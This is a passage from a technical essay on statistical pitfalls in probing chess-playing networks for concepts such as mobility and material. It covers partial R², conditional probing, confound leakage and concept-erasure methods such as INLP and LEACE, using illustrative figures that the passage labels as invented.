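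Suppose mobility and material are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and correlated at 0.6. At λ = 0.01, the largest value McGrath and colleagues tried for numerical concepts, the best compromise is a probe that puts a weight of 0.50 on each square and 0.29 on material, with an R² of 0.84. At 0.003, their smallest value, the weight on material falls to 0.09. The network represents mobility perfectly in both cases, but the probe still uses material. The exact numbers depend on the scale of the activations. The set-up is plausible, though, because McGrath and colleagues inferred from their results that AlphaZero's later layers encode the material difference quite compactly.

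When several activations carry nearly the same information, the L1 penalty makes the choice among them somewhat arbitrary. If two activations are exact copies, moving weight from one to the other changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. An L2 penalty would split the weight evenly, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. With near-copies, small random variations in the training sample can determine which activation an L1 probe uses.

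Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured this effect in a language model. They used L1 probes to find neurons whose activity predicts that the model will answer a question wrongly. On three sets of questions, the probes selected 22 neurons in total, out of 348,160 available each time. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, any two selections shared an average of between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top-ranked ones under an L2 penalty.

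The probes still predicted wrong answers, very well on one set of questions and weakly on another. So a sparse probe can make useful predictions while revealing little about which neurons matter. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes needed only a small share of the activations, and took this as a sign that parts of AlphaZero's network specialise in particular concepts. They may be right, but an L1 penalty tends to select few activations even when many others carry the same information.

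There is also evidence that tilting is often mild. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject, and controlled how strongly two of the labels were correlated in the training data. When they probed two language models, each probe's output tracked its own concept well until the correlation reached about 0.5, and less well beyond that. These concepts were easy to predict linearly from the models' activations, which is when a correlate can help a probe least. A mobility score that combines the freedom of every piece may be harder to predict. Mueller and colleagues also note that if two concepts are completely correlated in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions.

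When a probe's direction includes a correlated concept, this matters most if a researcher uses the direction for something other than prediction. Suppose the researcher tests whether the network uses mobility by adding a multiple of the mobility probe's direction to the activations. If that direction includes material, the addition also raises the network's internal value for material, and either concept could have changed the preferred move.

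### Why held-out positions do not help

McGrath and colleagues warned about this problem in their study. They wrote that a network might contain a concept confounded with the human one instead of the human concept itself, and that a trained probe does not show which one it has found. They tested their probes on held-out positions, but pointed out that this only shows that any confounder carries over to new positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, repeats the warning for probes in general, with the example of a probe for parts of speech that instead detects how common a word is.

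Testing a probe on held-out positions exposes overfitting, because chance patterns in the training positions won't recur there. But the correlation between material and mobility is about as strong in one random sample of the games as in another, so the test won't expose a probe that relies on it.

The simple probe from the start of this section shows the difference. It learned to predict mobility as 0.6 × material from positions where the correlation was 0.6. On new positions from the same source, its R² is again 0.36. On positions where material and mobility are uncorrelated, its average squared error is 1 + 0.6² = 1.36 and its R² is −0.36, which is worse than always predicting the mean. If the correlation is −0.6, as it might be in a collection of gambits, R² falls to −1.08. A probe that measured mobility itself would not fail this way, but we can tell the two probes apart only on positions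 where the correlation has changed.

McGrath and colleagues also split their data by position rather than by game, so two positions a move apart, with the same material and almost the same mobility, could end up in different sets. For numerical concepts they used fewer than two positions per game on average, so such pairs were probably too rare to change the scores much. Putting each game entirely in one set would remove these pairs, but both sets would still come from the same kind of play.

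*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) later applied the same kind of test as McGrath and colleagues to versions of Leela Chess Zero. It measures the presence of a concept by the probe's accuracy, corrected for guessing, on held-out positions from the same dataset. A probe that relied on a correlate would pass this test just as easily.

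## Partialling correlated concepts out of the label

One way to deal with a correlate is to keep the ordinary games and change the label. The researcher predicts each position's mobility from material and the other correlates, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on what is left. The material balance then no longer helps predict the label, at least not linearly.

With material, space, king safety and game phase as the correlates, the procedure has five steps:

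1. Compute mobility and the four correlates for every position, and put each game entirely into the training, validation or test set.
2. On the training positions, fit an ordinary least squares regression that predicts mobility from the four correlates.
3. Subtract this prediction from each position's mobility, using the weights from the training positions in all three sets. The difference is the residual.
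4. Train a probe to predict the residual from the activations.
5. Compute the probe's R² for the residual on the test positions.

In the earlier example, mobility and material both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.6, and material is the only correlated concept. The regression predicts mobility as 0.6 × material. A position with material 2 and mobility 1.2 has a residual of 0, because White is exactly as mobile as the regression predicts from White's extra material. A position with level material and the same mobility has a residual of 1.2. A linear probe that reads only material scores 0.36 on the original label and 0 on the residual.

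No chess study appears to have published scores of this kind for Stockfish's concepts. The experiments on how the method behaves come from language processing, psychology, brain imaging and medicine. The chess figures in this section are invented examples.

### Adjusting the label or both sides

Many people expect this procedure to give the same answer as a regression that includes material as an extra predictor. It often doesn't, and the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem explains why. Let c be the column of mobility values, K the table of correlates and Z the table of activations. The full regression is

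c = Kα + Zw + error,

where α and w are weights. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), a paper on regression that uses overdose deaths as its example, sets out the algebra. Multiply both sides by

M = I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a column by M subtracts the part that a least squares regression on the correlates predicts. The correlates predict themselves perfectly, so MK is zero and the equation becomes

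Mc = MZw + M × error.

According to the theorem, least squares gives the same estimate of w here as in the full regression. But M changes the activations as well as the label. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that residualising the predictor is crucial, while residualising the outcome is optional. The five steps above residualise only the outcome.

The noisy activation from the previous section, which equals mobility plus noise of the same variance, shows the difference. When it is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its weight in a full regression that includes material is 0.55. Partialling material out of the label alone lowers the weight to 0.45, and the probe's R² for the residual is 0.32. Partialling material out of the activation too brings the weight back to 0.55 and raises R² to 0.39. R² is lower when only the label is partialled because part of the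 noisy activation still correlates with material, and the probe can't subtract that part without a separate material reading.

If the activations also encode material exactly, adjusting the label is enough. The probe can then give material a weight of −0.23, which cancels the material in the noisy activation, and R² is 0.39 whether or not the activations are adjusted too. Label-only scores therefore depend partly on how well a layer encodes the correlates, even though the method is meant to remove their influence.

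*The Frisch--Waugh--Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that the theorem is linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose, so it holds despite the odd distributions of chess concepts. A penalty on the probe does matter, because weights need not reflect each predictor's unique contribution once a regression has an L1 or L2 penalty (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*). With the L1 penalty that McGrath and colleagues used, regressing the residualised label on the residualised activations still gives the same activation weights as the full regression, provided the full regression penalises only those weights.

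### Incremental and partial R²

Each of AlphaZero's layers has thousands of activations, but nobody needs to residualise them one by one. A researcher can get the same information from two regressions, one on the correlates alone and one on the correlates and activations together. With R²(K) and R²(K, Z) for their scores,

incremental R² = R²(K, Z) − R²(K)

partial R² = (R²(K, Z) − R²(K)) / (1 − R²(K)).

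The increment is a share of all the variance in mobility. Partial R² is a share of the variance that the correlates leave unexplained.

Suppose that material alone predicts 0.36 of the variance in mobility, and that activations that contain material predict 0.50. Adding material to these activations changes nothing, so R²(K, Z) is also 0.50. The increment is 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14, and partial R² is 0.14 / 0.64, or about 0.22. The table compares this case with three others, again with material as the only correlate:

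| What the activations carry | R² of activations alone | R² with material added | Increment | Partial R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Material and a little about mobility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| A noisy reading of mobility | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Mobility itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

An ordinary probe gives the two middle cases the same score, although the noisy reading contains much more information about mobility that can't be obtained from material. The last row shows that partialling doesn't penalize a network for the correlation between the concepts, since a network that represents mobility perfectly still gets a partial R² of 1.

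The increment in R² and partial R² can differ greatly when the correlates predict most of the concept. If the correlates explain 0.90 of the variance and adding the activations raises this to 0.95, the increment is 0.05 but partial R² is 0.50. Both are correct, but a reader also needs R²(K) to interpret them. Small errors in either regression also change partial R² a lot, because so little variance is left.

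On test positions, partial R² is one minus the ratio of the joint probe's squared error to that of the regression on the correlates alone. It can be negative, because an overfitted joint probe can predict worse than that regression.

### A lower bound from two ordinary scores

Published studies usually give the probe's own score, R²(Z), and not the joint score. That is enough for a lower bound. Giving every correlate a weight of zero turns the joint regression into the ordinary probe, so the best joint regression does at least as well:

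R²(K, Z) ≥ R²(Z).

Subtracting R²(K) from both sides and dividing by 1 − R²(K), which is positive unless the correlates predict the concept perfectly, gives

partial R² ≥ (R²(Z) − R²(K)) / (1 − R²(K)).

With a probe score of 0.50 and a correlate score of 0.36, the lower bound on the partial R² is 0.22. The partial R² equals this bound when the activations already contain material, but is higher, at 0.39, for the noisy reading. A researcher can calculate the bound from the positions and the engine's formulas, without the network.

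The derivation assumes that both scores are for the same concept and the same population of positions, and that the regressions are the best linear ones for that population. In practice, a probe is trained on a limited sample, often with a penalty, and both usually lower R²(Z). With 100,000 positions, the score of a regression on four correlates is almost unaffected by sample size, so the bound will tend to be too low. The argument still works if the researcher predicts mobility from the correlates with a nonlinear model, as long as the joint regression includes that model's prediction as an extra input.

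A bound of zero or less is uninformative. Suppose a layer carries no information about material but explains 0.30 of the variance in mobility through information about how freely the pieces can move, and that information is uncorrelated with material. The bound is (0.30 − 0.36) / 0.64 = −0.09, but the joint regression would have an R² of 0.66, giving a partial R² of 0.47.

### Conditional probing for yes/no concepts

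Subtracting a prediction from a yes/no label leaves a fraction, which can't be used to train a classifier. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a method that works with many kinds of classifier. They train one probe on a baseline together with the activations, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The score is the first probe's performance minus the second's. For a concept such as "White has a pinned rook", the baseline could be the values of material, space, king safety and game phase.

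They measure performance by the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. In bits, a probe that gives the correct answer a probability of one half loses 1 bit, and one that gives it a quarter loses 2. Let H(Y | B) be the lowest average loss that any probe of the chosen type can reach for the label Y from the baseline B. The conditional score then estimates

H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, Z).

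When a linear probe is scored by squared error instead of bits, the same subtraction gives the incremental R² times the concept's variance. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the true quantity can't be negative as long as the probe can ignore any of its inputs. This follows from the same reasoning as the lower bound.

Snoek and colleagues warn that adding confounds to the predictors and reporting the combined score does not control for them, because extra predictors can only improve the fit. The subtraction in conditional probing is therefore essential. Both probes include the confounds, so subtracting one score from the other cancels their contribution.

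Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. Their baseline was each model's input layer, which represents a word without its context. They compared the results with the usual practice of probing each layer separately and subtracting the baseline's score. For parts of speech in ELMo, the usual practice gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above the input and 0.16 for the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the second layer losing information that was already in the input. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech that was absent from the input layer lasted into deeper layers than it appeared to under the usual practice. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa.

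The usual subtraction should never exceed the conditional score, but it did in one case, by 0.18 bits to 0.17, for sentiment in ELMo's first layer above the input. Inequalities that hold for ideal probes can fail slightly for trained ones, and so can the lower bound on partial R².

### When the control misses part of the correlate

Least squares removes only linear dependence. In pleco, an extra rook usually adds much more mobility in an endgame than in a middlegame, so the effect of material on mobility depends on the phase. Suppose that mobility rises by 0.2 per unit of material in middlegames and by 1.0 in endgames, and that the sample is split evenly between the two. Suppose also that material has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each half, and that mobility has an overall variance of 1. A regression on material and game phase then gives a single slope of 0.6 for material and an R²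 of 0.36. Including the phase does not improve the fit, because the average lead in mobility is zero in both halves.

Suppose a layer encodes material separately for middlegames and endings and computes nothing about mobility. It predicts 0.52 of the variance, so its partial R² is (0.52 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.25, all of which comes from material. If the researcher adds the product of material and phase to the correlates, the correlates also predict 0.52 and the partial R² falls to zero.

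Snoek and colleagues mention this limit of linear adjustment for brain scans, where a nonlinear classifier could still use the confound, and suggest removing it with nonlinear regression. Chess probes face the problem even when they are linear, because the network's layers are nonlinear. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* observes that authors often write that they controlled for a variable when they did not. A study that claimed to control for game phase with one linear term would be an example.

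Controlling for a noisy measurement causes a similar problem. In the psychology paper *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, the correlation correctly fell to −0.02. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, only 40 per cent of whose variance came from the real temperature, the correlation was still 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, a spurious association remained after this control 92 per cent of the time.

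Material can be a noisy measure of whatever raises mobility, even though Stockfish calculates it without error, because it includes pawns, which the mobility term ignores. In the earlier example, accounting for the pawn difference raised R² from 0.36 to 0.48. If a researcher partials out only material, a network that counts pieces and pawns gets a partial R² of 0.12 / 0.64, or about 0.19, without computing mobility at all.

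Westfall and Yarkoni show that false positives become more common as samples grow, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the association that the noisy control did not remove. With the 30,000 test positions that McGrath and colleagues used for each numerical concept, a spurious partial R² of 0.19 would pass any ordinary significance test.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend that psychologists estimate how unreliable their measures are and build that into a statistical model. Chess researchers can avoid this step for material by replacing the material score with separate differences in pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen counts, which are exact. Space and king safety are harder to treat this way, because the network may encode its own version of either concept rather than Stockfish's.

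### Errors that the adjustment introduces

Adjusting the activations can also introduce a confound into them. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with medical data in *Confound-leakage*. They tried to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls using 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that the model ranks a random person with ADHD above a random control, so guessing gives 0.5. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.71 on the original features and 0.86 after they regressed age, sex, education and a depression score out of every feature.

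Hamdan and colleagues tested whether the adjustment had uncovered information that the confounds had been hiding. They shuffled each feature among the participants, which destroys any relation to the diagnosis, and then adjusted for depression alone. The forest still scored 0.84. Since the shuffled features contained no information about the diagnosis, the regression must have added information about depression, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61.

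Regressing an activation on material and subtracting the prediction can add information about material. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so an activation may be exactly 0 in half of the positions. If its regression weight on material is 0.1, the subtraction changes each of those zeros to −0.1 × material. The adjusted activation has no linear correlation with material in the training positions, but a decision tree that can identify the former zeros can recover material from them.

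Hamdan and colleagues found leakage with decision trees, random forests and small neural networks, but no evidence of it with linear models. Linear chess probes are therefore probably safe, but adjusting the inputs to the small nonlinear classifier in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* would risk leakage. Adjusting only the label or using conditional probing leaves the activations unchanged and avoids this form of leakage.

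Shuffling is a useful check, but it can miss leakage. In a simulation where a feature and a target were related only through a confound, adjusting for the confound should have reduced R² to about zero. Instead, a decision tree's R² rose from 0.29 to 0.42, and the check missed this because the shuffled version scored −0.01. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) regressed out sex, age and education, as standard practice recommends, before predicting mental performance from speech. They describe the result as another case of leakage.

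Fitting the adjustment to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets is a different error, and it pushes scores down. Snoek and colleagues predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. When they fitted the adjustment this way, accuracy fell below chance in all the white-matter analyses and some of the grey-matter ones. When they instead fitted it on each training set and applied it to the matching test set, accuracy was above chance in every analysis, though lower than without adjustment.

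An extreme case shows how adjusting the whole dataset for a confound can push a classifier's accuracy below chance. If the confound is identical to the target, the adjustment gives every feature a correlation of exactly zero with the target. Any feature that correlates positively with the target in the training set must then correlate negatively with it in the test set, so whatever the classifier learns is wrong there. Snoek and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 features of pure noise and got 0 per cent correct.

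They expect a similar bias when a researcher adjusts a numerical label, as in the procedure for mobility. With 100,000 positions and a few correlates, the bias is probably tiny, but fitting the regression only on the training positions takes no extra work. *Family lexicon*, a study that relates language models to brain recordings, does this when removing the effect of the length of people's and places' names.

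### Removing part of the concept

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a confound. Stockfish's total score includes material. Suppose that material supplies 80 per cent of the total's variance, and that the positional terms supply the other 20 per cent and are uncorrelated with material. A probe on a network that encodes only material then predicts the total with an R² of 0.80, and partialling out material reduces this to 0. The original 0.80 wasn't a false detection, because material accounts for most of the total's variance. The partialled score measures only whether the network represents the positional terms.

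Mobility is a less clear case. In the equation from the section on correlations, mobility difference = n × e + a × d, partialling out the lead in pieces, d, removes most of the second term and leaves the freedom of the pieces. This suits a test of whether a network understands that a bishop is hemmed in, but not a test of whether it computes Stockfish's mobility term, because the adjustment removes part of that term's definition. Adjusting for king safety goes further and subtracts some of mobility's own effect, at least in pleco, where a lead in mobility is one of the inputs to the danger around the enemy king.

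*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, a paper on brain biomarkers, argues that the research question, not the data, determines which variables are confounds. It also warns that adjusting for many confounds may remove the signal of interest completely. For example, if a chess probe's label is the difference between White's mobility and Black's mobility, those two variables predict it without error. Partialling both out of the label therefore leaves a residual of zero in every position, and partial R² becomes 0 / 0.

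It makes sense to report scores for several sets of correlates: piece counts alone, then piece counts with their phase interactions, then space and king safety as well. If mobility's partial R² is 0.40 after each of the first two adjustments and 0.05 after the third, the network may not represent mobility, or the last adjustment may have removed too much of the mobility label's own variation. These scores can't distinguish the two explanations, but they show that the result depends on whether one adjusts for space and king safety.

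### The same score from the board

A partial R² well above zero doesn't show that the network computed anything. The network's input encodes which piece stands on which square, and a linear probe on that input can learn that a knight in the centre can usually move to more squares than a knight in the corner. Piece counts don't supply this information about mobility, so it survives the adjustment. The probe on the input can't account for a pawn blocking a bishop, because that depends on the positions of both pieces together and a linear probe only adds up separate contributions. A deeper layer that computed mobility would have to include such interactions.

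Without partialling, a mobility probe on a deeper layer could beat the probe on the input by using the material difference. Partialling removes this advantage, and the comparison with the input then accounts for what a linear probe could learn from the placement of single pieces. If a layer's partial R² is 0.22, it has added very little when the input's is 0.20, but the case that the network computes mobility is much stronger when the input's is 0.03.

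The comparison is fair only if both probes receive the correlates. Suppose a linear probe on the board can recover the noisy reading of mobility from the earlier example but no usable reading of the material difference, while a deeper layer keeps the noisy reading and adds the exact material difference. With a label-only adjustment, the probe on the board scores 0.32 and the probe on the layer scores 0.39, which looks like progress on mobility even though the network has computed only material. Adding material to both probes removes this difference, giving each a partial R² of 0.39.

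A layer may also discard some board information while computing something new about mobility, and its partial R² could then fall below the board's. Conditional probing accounts for this if the baseline includes both the board and the correlates, much as Hewitt and colleagues used a language model's input layer as a baseline. The score then measures how much the layer adds to a linear prediction from the correlates and the board together.

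## Removing correlated concepts from the activations

Another approach is to edit the activations instead of the mobility label. The researcher removes information about material from every position's activations, then trains a mobility probe on what remains. If the probe still does well, its success can't come from a linear reading of material. A poor score is harder to interpret, because removing information about material usually removes some information about mobility too. The experiments on these methods used text, photographs and medical images, and the chess figures below are again invented.

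### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It needs the activations for a set of examples and a label for the concept to remove. They designed it for categories such as gender, but note that it extends to linear regression, so it could also remove the material difference:

1. Train a linear probe for material, with weights w.
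2. Replace each position's activations z with Pz, where P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw). This subtracts the part of z that lies along w, so the probe now makes the same prediction for every position.
3. Train a new material probe on the projected activations and project out its direction as well.
4. Repeat until no linear probe predicts material better than a constant does.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Each round removes one dimension from the activations.

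INLP is designed to defeat only linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to vectors for words associated with men or women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has just two activations, one equal to material and the other to mobility. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A mobility probe scores 1.00. Suppose also that the material probe's direction tilts towards mobility, as a penalty or a maximum-margin rule can cause, and is (0.8, 0.6). Projecting it out gives

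new material activation = 0.36 × material − 0.48 × mobility

new mobility activation = 0.64 × mobility − 0.48 × material.

A position with material 2 and mobility 1 moves to (0.24, −0.32). Its mobility activation is now negative, even though White is more mobile than average. Both new activations are multiples of a single number, 0.8 × mobility − 0.6 × material, and the best mobility probe on that number has an R² of 0.46. The network computed mobility perfectly, so the lower score is due only to the removal.

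Material is still slightly predictable, with an R² of 0.03, so a second round of INLP projects out the only direction left. This reduces the mobility score to 0.

INLP would remove mobility even if the first probe were untilted. That probe would put all its weight on the material activation, so the first projection would leave mobility intact. But mobility predicts material with an R² of 0.36, so the next material probe would use mobility, and INLP would project that out too. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so two rounds wouldn't remove everything, but INLP would still remove any direction that helps to predict material, including those that encode mobility.

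Removing another concept can also weaken mobility in the activations if the network stores the two along directions that aren't orthogonal. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, considered two features stored along directions with cosine similarity ρ. Projecting out one direction leaves only 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, whether or not the features are correlated in the data. A different linear map can remove one feature's contribution and preserve the other's exactly, but it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). If the directions are identical or opposite, no linear map can do both.

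### Mixing and loss

Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues describes the same failure more generally. It builds on their lemma about tilted maximum-margin probes and holds under the same assumptions. Here, material is the concept to remove and mobility is the concept to keep. The theorem has two parts.

If the material probe gives weight to both concepts, the first projection mixes the material features with the mobility features. Later projections can't undo this, so removing the remaining material information also removes mobility information. If the probe uses only the mobility features, the first projection damages those and leaves the material features unchanged.

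Each projection shrinks the activations if the new probe's direction is linearly independent of the earlier ones and the activations vary along it. After enough rounds, the activations can all be zero.

To test whether INLP removes only the unwanted concept, Kumar and colleagues again trained classifiers on examples that all shared one value of that concept, so using it could not improve their predictions. They then froze each classifier and applied INLP to its input. If INLP removed only the unwanted concept, the classifier's accuracy would not change.

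On their artificial sentences, with length as the unwanted concept, accuracy at detecting number words eventually fell to 50 per cent. It fell faster when the two labels were more strongly correlated. They also tried three real datasets:

| Task | Concept removed | Accuracy after INLP, when the labels were correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Random guessing |
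| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60 per cent |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from words and location | Below 60 per cent |

Stopping early wasn't safe either. In the artificial data with labels that agreed 80 per cent of the time, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh projection. The classifier had ignored sentence length before the removal, but by then the projections had made it depend on length so much that changing a sentence's length changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

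These results probably overstate the danger for a chess probe. The frozen classifiers couldn't adapt when a projection moved the features they relied on, but a chess researcher would train a new mobility probe after removing material. A new probe can adjust to mixing, though it can't recover information that the projections have destroyed. In the two-dimensional example, a new probe still reached 0.46 after the first round.

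### Closed-form erasure

Later methods avoid repeated projections. The 2022 paper *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* removed gender from word vectors with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means. This prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the other relations among the words less.

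Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest edit that does the job. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, takes the same inputs as INLP and changes the activations x to

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

μ is the mean of the activations, and W is a whitening matrix, which makes them uncorrelated with equal variance. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, and W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, reverses the whitening. For a single numerical concept such as material, the formula is equivalent to two regressions. We first predict material from the activations, then regress each activation on that prediction and subtract the fitted values.

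Belrose and colleagues proved that, for yes/no concepts and categories, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same mean activations. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual losses for linear probes. For numerical concepts such as material, the guarantee covers only squared error, and the condition is that every activation has zero covariance with the concept. Their method, LEACE, meets these conditions while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit LEACE.

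LEACE makes a much smaller edit than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from a layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the categories better than by always guessing the most common one.

The choice of eraser also affects how much a network appears to depend on a concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't account for correlations between activations. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. A researcher using only the older method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

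### What the later methods escape

Kumar and colleagues conjectured that any removal method based on probing classifiers would fail in similar ways. Much of their argument doesn't apply to LEACE. It uses covariances rather than a maximum-margin boundary, so the lemma about tilted probes doesn't apply, and it needs only one step, so it avoids the cumulative damage that repeated projections do to the activations.

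In the two-dimensional example, LEACE sets the material activation to zero and turns the mobility activation into mobility − 0.6 × material, which is the residual from the previous section. A new probe predicts this residual perfectly and predicts the original mobility label with an R² of 0.64, compared with 0.46 and then 0 for INLP. No linear probe on the edited activations could predict the original label better, because material accounts for the other 0.36 of its variance and the edited activations are uncorrelated with material.

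But LEACE can't remove a concept without distorting linear scores for a correlated one. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this for two associated yes/no labels in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose that White is the more mobile side in 80 per cent of the positions where it leads in material and in 20 per cent of the others. A linear score that tracked mobility and ignored material would have a higher average in the first group. But once LEACE has removed the material label, every linear score must have the same average in both groups. Any useful mobility score must therefore compensate, for instance by underrating White's mobility when White is ahead in material.

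He and colleagues measured how removing a correlated concept affects performance on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without. After LEACE, a linear probe's area under the curve fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the lung was still there, and judging by the linear probe alone would greatly overstate how much LEACE had removed.

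The removed concept can also remain in nonlinear form. He and colleagues applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image networks. On new images, linear probes for the erased attribute averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, close to chance, but small neural network probes averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

Nonlinear traces of material can produce false positives even in a linear mobility probe. For example, the layer from the previous section encodes material separately for middlegames and endgames but computes nothing about mobility. LEACE removes overall material from this layer but leaves the contrast between the phases, which predicts mobility with an R² of 0.16.

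In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) presented SPLICE, a method that removes the activations' covariance with one concept while leaving their covariance with another unchanged. It could, for example, remove material and preserve mobility. However, SPLICE deletes the same directions as LEACE, and they proved that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after a probe without a penalty is retrained. SPLICE therefore has no advantage over LEACE for a newly trained probe of this kind. It can help with a penalised probe, such as the L1 probes of McGrath and colleagues, or when the edited activations go back into a frozen network.

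He and colleagues instead removed the differences between images with and without a tube only among images with the same diagnosis, which raised the linear probe's score from 0.731 to 0.865. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement in some of their INLP experiments, training each probe on examples from a single class of the main task.

A version for numerical chess concepts could apply LEACE to the part of material that mobility doesn't predict. In the two-dimensional example, mobility can then still be predicted with an R² of 1.00, while its R² drops to 0 for a layer that encodes only material. The method would still fail on a layer that stores only the sum of the two concepts. It also uses the mobility label to decide what to delete, so the researcher would have to fit it only on the training positions.

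### Separating the directions

Other methods adjust the directions found for correlated concepts instead of deleting one of them. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) represented each concept by a concept activation vector, a direction in activation space that they found by regressing the activations on the concept's label. In the two-dimensional example, this gives (1, 0.6) for material and (0.6, 1) for mobility. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.88, even though the network stores the concepts in separate activations.

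Erogullari and colleagues trained all the directions together, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = concept loss + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the concept directions, so the penalty is zero when they are all perpendicular to each other and have length 1. On photographs of faces and computer-generated images of birds, the directions became almost perpendicular within 300 passes through the data, and the average area under the curve fell only slightly. Some concepts became easier to detect and others harder. Among the face attributes, detection of "young" worsened the most. When α was very large, accuracy collapsed.

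The adjusted directions were better for editing images. Adding the original "necktie" direction to an image's internal representation added a moustache and glasses along with the tie, while the adjusted direction added a tie without them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists this method among the remedies for entangled concepts, but argues that methods that analyse one concept at a time can't isolate that concept's unique contribution.

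Perpendicular directions don't solve the detection problem in chess. The two activations in the example are already perpendicular, and their values still correlate at 0.6. In a layer that encodes only material, a mobility direction forced to be perpendicular to material would be unrelated to both concepts. Its score would fall, but too strong a penalty could also lower the score.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure how much one concept's score falls, as a share of its original value, when LEACE removes another. For mobility in the two-dimensional example, this share is 1 − 0.64/1.00 = 0.36. They then edit the activations more flexibly by training a transformation that separates the concepts before erasure. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples by an average of 21.89 points, with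 similar amounts of the unwanted concept left behind. The method suits a researcher who wants a better classifier, but in a test of what a network represents, the separation might come from the transformation rather than the network.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove nonlinear information about a concept. They repeatedly train a small neural network to detect the concept, then change each example's activations to make detection harder. They shift activations only along directions in which those of similar natural examples vary. Across 119 settings in text and images, this generally removed more of the concept for the same damage to other concepts. Chess might be harder, because if material and mobility rise and fall together in similar positions, the permitted shifts would tend to change both.

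### When removal and partialling answer different questions

No published study of a chess network uses any of these removal or disentangling methods. McGrath and colleagues rely on probes, as does *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* includes experiments with concept steering, which usually means adding a concept's direction to the activations.

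If someone did try LEACE on a chess network, the result could differ greatly from a partialled score. The table gives the R² for the original mobility label before and after LEACE removes material, with the same correlation of 0.6:

| What the layer carries | Before removal | After removal | Partial R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material only | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Material and mobility | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
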